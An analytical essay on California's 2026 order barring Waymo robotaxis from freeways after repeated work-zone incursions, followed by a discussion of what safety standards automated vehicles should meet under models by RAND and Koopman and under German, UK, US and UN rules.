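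On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. Its spokesperson told KQED that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" there because they had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. According to the statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the latest incidents occurred even after the May 18 incidents had led to restrictions and corrective actions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to both Waymo's public service and its driverless testing. The order did not affect Waymo's service on surface streets.

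Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV had cited caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The one for closed freeway lanes had no permanent remedy yet. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. A Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix it on November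 6. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the mistake resembles the one in Uber's test car, which discarded a pedestrian's past movements whenever it reclassified her.

At the end of November the company was still working on the freeway remedy. It doesn't appear to have returned to freeways anywhere by early December.

### Did the regulator stop a real hazard?

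Nobody got hurt in the freeway incidents, so the case for the order depends on what could have happened. Waymo's filings list 24 incursions in 2026 without a collision, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in up to 12% of incursions. In October and early November the cars were entering closed lanes at a rate of about 100 times a year. At that rate, the expected number of collisions could be anywhere from one in several decades to about a dozen a year.

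Freeway workers are also unusually exposed, because they stand on the road behind cones that wouldn't stop a car and rely on drivers to obey the cones. Waymo's cars could still detect people and brake for them inside the construction zones, but a worker may step out from behind a truck, and a car at freeway speed needs a long distance to stop. Waymo itself called the fault a safety defect and restricted freeway driving twice in spring without an order from California, which supports the DMV's view that the hazard was real.

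Waymo's failed fixes also gave the DMV a reason that doesn't depend on any estimate of harm. The company had tried better closure information in April, new software in June and another update on November 6, and its cars drove into closed lanes after each. Having misjudged three repairs, Waymo was a poor judge of whether a fourth would work. Other regulators would probably want outside evidence at that point, whatever the fleet's record elsewhere.

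Defenders of Waymo can answer that the order penalized mistakes that are easy to see. A robotaxi driving through cones makes a memorable video, while a human driver who does the same usually goes unrecorded. Crashes in US work zones killed roughly 900 people a year in the early 2020s, and humans were driving nearly all of the vehicles involved. Nobody publishes the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes, so the DMV could not have known whether Waymo's rate was worse. The school bus in Austin shows that counting only the robotaxi's violation can be misleading.

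Keeping a safe fleet off freeways could also lead to deaths. Suppose Waymo would have driven a million freeway miles a week, human drivers have 0.6 deaths per 100 million freeway miles, and Waymo would have 80% fewer. If people drove all those miles instead, the ban would lead to about one extra death every four years. At 100 incursions a year, at least one in 400 would have to kill somebody to cancel the benefit of letting Waymo drive on freeways.

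| Out of every 400 incursions | Number |
|---|---|
| Deaths that would cancel the assumed benefit of freeway service | 1 |
| Most collisions compatible with the clean record so far | 47 |

The evidence is therefore far too thin to show whether the incursions were killing more or fewer people than the service would save. The estimated benefit also favors Waymo, because the 80% reduction comes from city streets and because many passengers would still take a Waymo by a slower route instead of a car with a human driver.

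Because the figures are so uncertain, the scope of the order matters. The DMV restricted only the part of the operating domain where the failures had occurred and where nobody yet has a good crash comparison. A ban on the entire service would have put people back into human-driven cars on the streets where Waymo's advantage is well established. The narrower restriction seems a reasonable response to a recurring fault. The criticism that the DMV punished Waymo because its failures were visible would be stronger if the DMV had acted on the first video in May.

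The charge does apply to how the DMV might lift the ban. According to ABC News, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV will learn very little if it only waits for a few months to pass without an embarrassing clip. It could instead ask Waymo what share of closures its cars handle correctly in tests with a human driver on board, and compare that with what other vehicles do at the same sites.

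Waymo would need to pass 3,000 different road closures without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that its software misreads fewer than one in 1,000, according to the rule of three. The closures must be different because once the software has handled one layout correctly, sending another hundred cars past the same cones adds almost no evidence about its error rate.

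## Whether being safer than the average driver is enough

California barred Waymo from its freeways over a fault that had hurt nobody, although Waymo's cars have a far better safety record than human drivers on city streets. The industry usually argues that total harm matters most, so if a car kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces, more people die with each year of delay in approving it.

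### The case for starting early

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly road deaths in a future with automated cars and in one without them. The user supplies the assumptions, such as how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread, and how safe automated cars are at first and later.

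In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two:

| | Release early | Wait |
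|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Safety by 2035 | About 90% better | Not yet on sale |
| Years until the cars do 80% of the driving | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Part of the reasoning is that the cars learn from driving, so they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND says this had no influence on the report, and the calculation is simple enough to check.

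### When waiting would do as well

A stripped-down version needs only one line:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automation × share of driving the cars do × how much safer they are

A simple model assumes 40,000 deaths a year and has the cars' safety and their share of driving grow linearly, with the share levelling off at 80%. Its totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND's scenario has travel growing, but early release still saves about twice as many lives. The model can therefore be used to examine what the result depends on.

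| Change to the assumptions | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 430,000 |
| Distrust doubles the time early cars need to reach 80% of driving | 440,000 | 430,000 |
| A backlash takes early cars off the road from 2025 to 2035 | 440,000 | 430,000 |
| Cars improve just as fast without being on sale, so the wait ends in 2035 | 840,000 | 580,000 |

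Even if the cars did not improve by learning on the road, releasing them early would still save more lives than waiting, because they would already do 30% of the driving by 2035 and cars released later would have to catch up. Waiting would save more lives only if the better cars released in 2035 were doing 80% of the driving within about 11 years, which would be fast, given how long Americans keep their cars.

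A backlash is the more serious threat. Kalra told RAND that one could halt the industry, and that the right time to release driverless cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. So far a ten-year ban looks pessimistic, since Waymo kept growing after the Cruise crash in San Francisco ended Cruise's driverless service. But no driverless car has yet killed many people at once, and the reaction to that might be very different.

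In the simple version of the model, even a car that starts 10% worse than human drivers and still becomes 90% better by 2035 leads to only about 6,000 more deaths than one that starts 10% better, because few are on the road in the early years. This small difference matters because nobody could tell the two cars apart on release day. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles. The outcome then depends on the later improvement, which is a forecast.

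On city streets, Waymo is much more than 10% safer than the average driver, so the case for deploying it there doesn't depend on a forecast. The argument for releasing cars that are only slightly safer matters more for newer companies and for freeways.

### What a lower total can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks that reducing total harm is necessary but not enough. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), he and Widen, a law professor, object to deploying vehicles in the hope that they will become safer later, because this exposes people on the road today to extra danger for the sake of future road users. They also think that several complaints would remain even if deaths did fall.

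One consideration besides average safety is negligence. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court judges the driver on that act, and 40 years of careful driving affects only the penalty. Even having saved a thousand lives would not excuse the death. Koopman and Widen want to apply the same rule to software and hold the manufacturer responsible.

Total road deaths can also fall while some people's risk rises. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which kill three times as many pedestrians as cars do now. US pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to 22,500, but total road deaths would fall by almost half.

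A company may know about a fault that it could repair at reasonable cost. The lives its cars save elsewhere don't justify leaving the fault unrepaired, because the repaired cars would save those lives too.

A good overall safety record can also hide harm caused by the software, if the cars' emergency braking prevents more deaths than the software causes. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that, after adjustments, early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

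In Koopman's most extreme example, all cars in the United States drive themselves and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that hardly anyone judges safety by the number of deaths alone.

Koopman instead proposes minimum standards that a fleet must meet all at once, so that exceeding one can't make up for missing another. The fleet should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, put no group at substantially greater risk, have no unrepaired safety defects, and do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that the industry's existing definitions of safety carry over assumptions from vehicles that a person supervises.

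### The people a safer fleet would have saved

Human drivers continue to kill people while regulators deliberate. The police can often establish which drunk or speeding driver killed someone, but nobody can tell which victims a driverless fleet would have saved. As a result, victims' families can't sue over the delay, and newspapers don't connect the deaths with it.

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that, other things being equal, we should reduce road deaths if we can keep most of the benefits of driving. It goes further than most of the industry by suggesting that we may have to reconsider whether ordinary driving is permissible once automated cars are safer and cost about the same. Koopman could answer that other things aren't equal if the remaining deaths fall on different people.

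However, the school-zone example is weaker than it looks. A company whose cars ran red lights outside schools could fix the fault, so in practice nobody would have to choose between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 dead people of all ages. The example makes a very good case for that repair, but it doesn't settle the much harder question of whether to bring back human drivers if a repair were impossible.

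Much of Koopman's case is also a prediction about what the public will accept. Public outrage is a reason for caution if it would slow the spread of safer cars, but in the simple model it would cancel the benefit only if it doubled the adoption time or kept the cars off the road for a decade. The objection about pedestrians is stronger because it doesn't depend on public outrage.

A court can punish negligence without banning the fleet, just as it can make a hospital pay for a botched operation without closing its surgical wards. Licence rules are a poor guide here, as Koopman partly concedes, because thousands of cars have in effect the same driver. Waymo's fleet covers over 4 million miles a week, about as much as 16,000 Americans drive. One person who repeatedly passed stopped school buses would lose their licence, but nobody would take away 16,000 licences because a few of their holders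 did it. But Waymo can change all its cars in a month, whereas no one can retrain 16,000 people that quickly, so it's fair to expect a fleet to stop repeating a mistake.

A delay in releasing the cars leads to many more deaths if it also sets back later adoption. In the simple model, releasing them two years later results in fewer than 300 additional deaths in those two years. If every later stage of adoption also runs two years late, the total by 2070 is about 49,000. Pausing an existing service for a few weeks to repair it is unlikely to set back adoption in this way, so the argument against waiting for perfection is a weak argument against fixing a known fault.

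### One fleet under four standards

A hypothetical automated fleet kills 50 people a year on roads where human drivers would kill 100. In five of the 50 deaths, the car detects a person lying in plain view, classifies them as litter and drives on, which no sober driver would do.

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Under its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), an automated system should be licensed only if it promises less harm than human drivers, "a positive balance of risks". Risks that technology can't avoid don't count against it if the balance is positive. The imaginary fleet meets this standard on total harm, but its maker must also keep improving cars it has already delivered where possible and reasonable, including by installing a better classifier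 if one exists.

The commission also prohibits offsetting one victim against another, but that rule is about cars programmed to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, and this car made no such choice. A closer comparison is the commission's example of an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the maker isn't liable if it took all reasonable precautions. The commission's rules were only recommendations, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) says they paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

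Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, who don't count as careful. Koopman (2024) links 28% of US road deaths to alcohol, 26% to speed, 9% to distraction and 2% to drowsiness. As a rough estimate, removing these deaths would leave 35 of the 100 if the groups don't overlap, and 72 if all the deaths in the other groups also involve alcohol. The imaginary fleet, with 50 deaths, could therefore pass or fail this standard, even before anyone adjusts for the miles that careless drivers cover.

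The British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes judging safety by ten principles, with no numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. The principles cover behaviour such as obeying traffic law and temporary restrictions at roadworks, responding to hazards, following instructions from the emergency services and not raising the risk to any group disproportionately. Driving over someone in plain view clearly breaches the principle on hazards, so the transport secretary could refuse the fleet even though it halves deaths. But the Act requires only "particular regard" to the principles, and the tests might never include a person lying in the road.

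These principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full regulatory framework should be ready by late 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and regulators don't approve the cars before sale. NHTSA can pursue a recall later if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen explain that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how severe and likely the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice NHTSA applies this test to particular features and faults, so it would give little weight to the halved death toll, while five deaths with the same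 cause are the kind of problem recalls are meant to address.

The other 45 deaths might get no attention, and the same would be true of 150 deaths with no common cause. Koopman points out that by this standard, even the most dangerous car on the road is safe enough if nobody can identify a specific fault. States can set their own conditions through permits, as California did.

A new United Nations regulation combines the two approaches. A UN forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must argue this in a safety case and monitor the cars once they are in use. The imaginary fleet would fail if its maker could reasonably have prevented the five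 deaths, regardless of the total number of deaths.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

Requiring both conditions seems better than either alone, because a fleet that is bad in many small ways can pass a test of specific faults, and a test of the total can miss a fault that is easy to repair. Neither condition settles what to do with the fleet while its engineers work on a fix. Taking all the cars off the road would add about one death a week, since people would drive instead, while the fault kills about one person every ten weeks. A complete ban would have to speed up the repair a great deal to be worthwhile. But if all five of the fault's deaths each year happened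 on unlit rural roads where human drivers would have killed three people, taking the fleet off only those roads would save at least two lives a year.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

In a survey experiment with 499 people, Liu and colleagues asked some whether they would accept various frequencies of fatal crashes from human-driven cars, and asked others the same about self-driving cars. Respondents held self-driving cars to a stricter standard. In Koopman and Widen's summary of the result, people might tolerate self-driving cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

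Being four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, and being a hundred times as safe means 99% fewer. The imaginary fleet, with half the deaths, would meet neither threshold. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes equals being 20 times as safe, which would fall between the two thresholds if deaths fell by as much.

Lawmakers have good reasons not to turn these numbers into legal requirements. Survey respondents can ask for a hundredfold improvement without giving anything up, and they aren't told about the people who would die while engineers worked on it. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million, so their answers may depend on the range of risks offered. They may also compare the car with themselves rather than with the average driver, and most drivers think they are better than average.

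People's behavior can be just as hard to interpret. Waymo's passengers evidently find its cars safe enough to pay for a ride, but ticket sales don't show what level of safety would be acceptable to cyclists, who didn't choose to share the road with them.

British evidence suggests that the wording of a standard matters as well as the number. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful" as the benchmark, 56% of consultation respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, though such respondents are not a representative sample. The Department for Transport later commissioned six workshops with members of the public, which found moderate support. Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's.

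### Disliking disasters and doubting the odds

A person can accept the published rate of severe failures and still reject a fleet because they think those failures are especially bad, perhaps because they could kill many people at once. Someone else who doesn't think the failures are especially bad can reject the same fleet because they don't believe the published rate.

Doubt alone can produce demands like those in the survey. Suppose a company says its cars have one severe failure per 100 million miles. A sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is 50 times higher. The rate the sceptic should expect is

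0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 per 100 million miles

This person would want the company's figure to be about six times better than a figure they could trust completely. Some of the fourfold or fivefold margin that Liu and colleagues found may reflect the same distrust, because people who are given a crash rate in a survey don't necessarily believe it. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they would accept the car if they were certain of the number.

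More miles driven, outside audits and prompt reports of failures should persuade a reasonable sceptic who doubts the failure rate. They will do little to reassure someone who accepts the rate but dislikes what happens when the car fails. For that person, the company would have to make the worst failures less damaging, for instance by having its cars drive more slowly near pedestrians, or by installing new software on a few cars at a time so that one bad update can't reach the whole fleet.

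The imaginary fleet has 45 ordinary deaths a year and five from the strange error, compared with 100 deaths from human drivers. Someone who accepts these figures and still prefers human drivers has to count each of the five deaths as worse than 11 ordinary ones. That is a value judgement, which more driving data can't refute. Someone who counts all deaths equally and still prefers human drivers has to believe that the error's true rate is more than 55 deaths a year, or about 14 every three months. If the next three months bring one or two such deaths, and the company isn't hiding any, that belief is almost certainly wrong.
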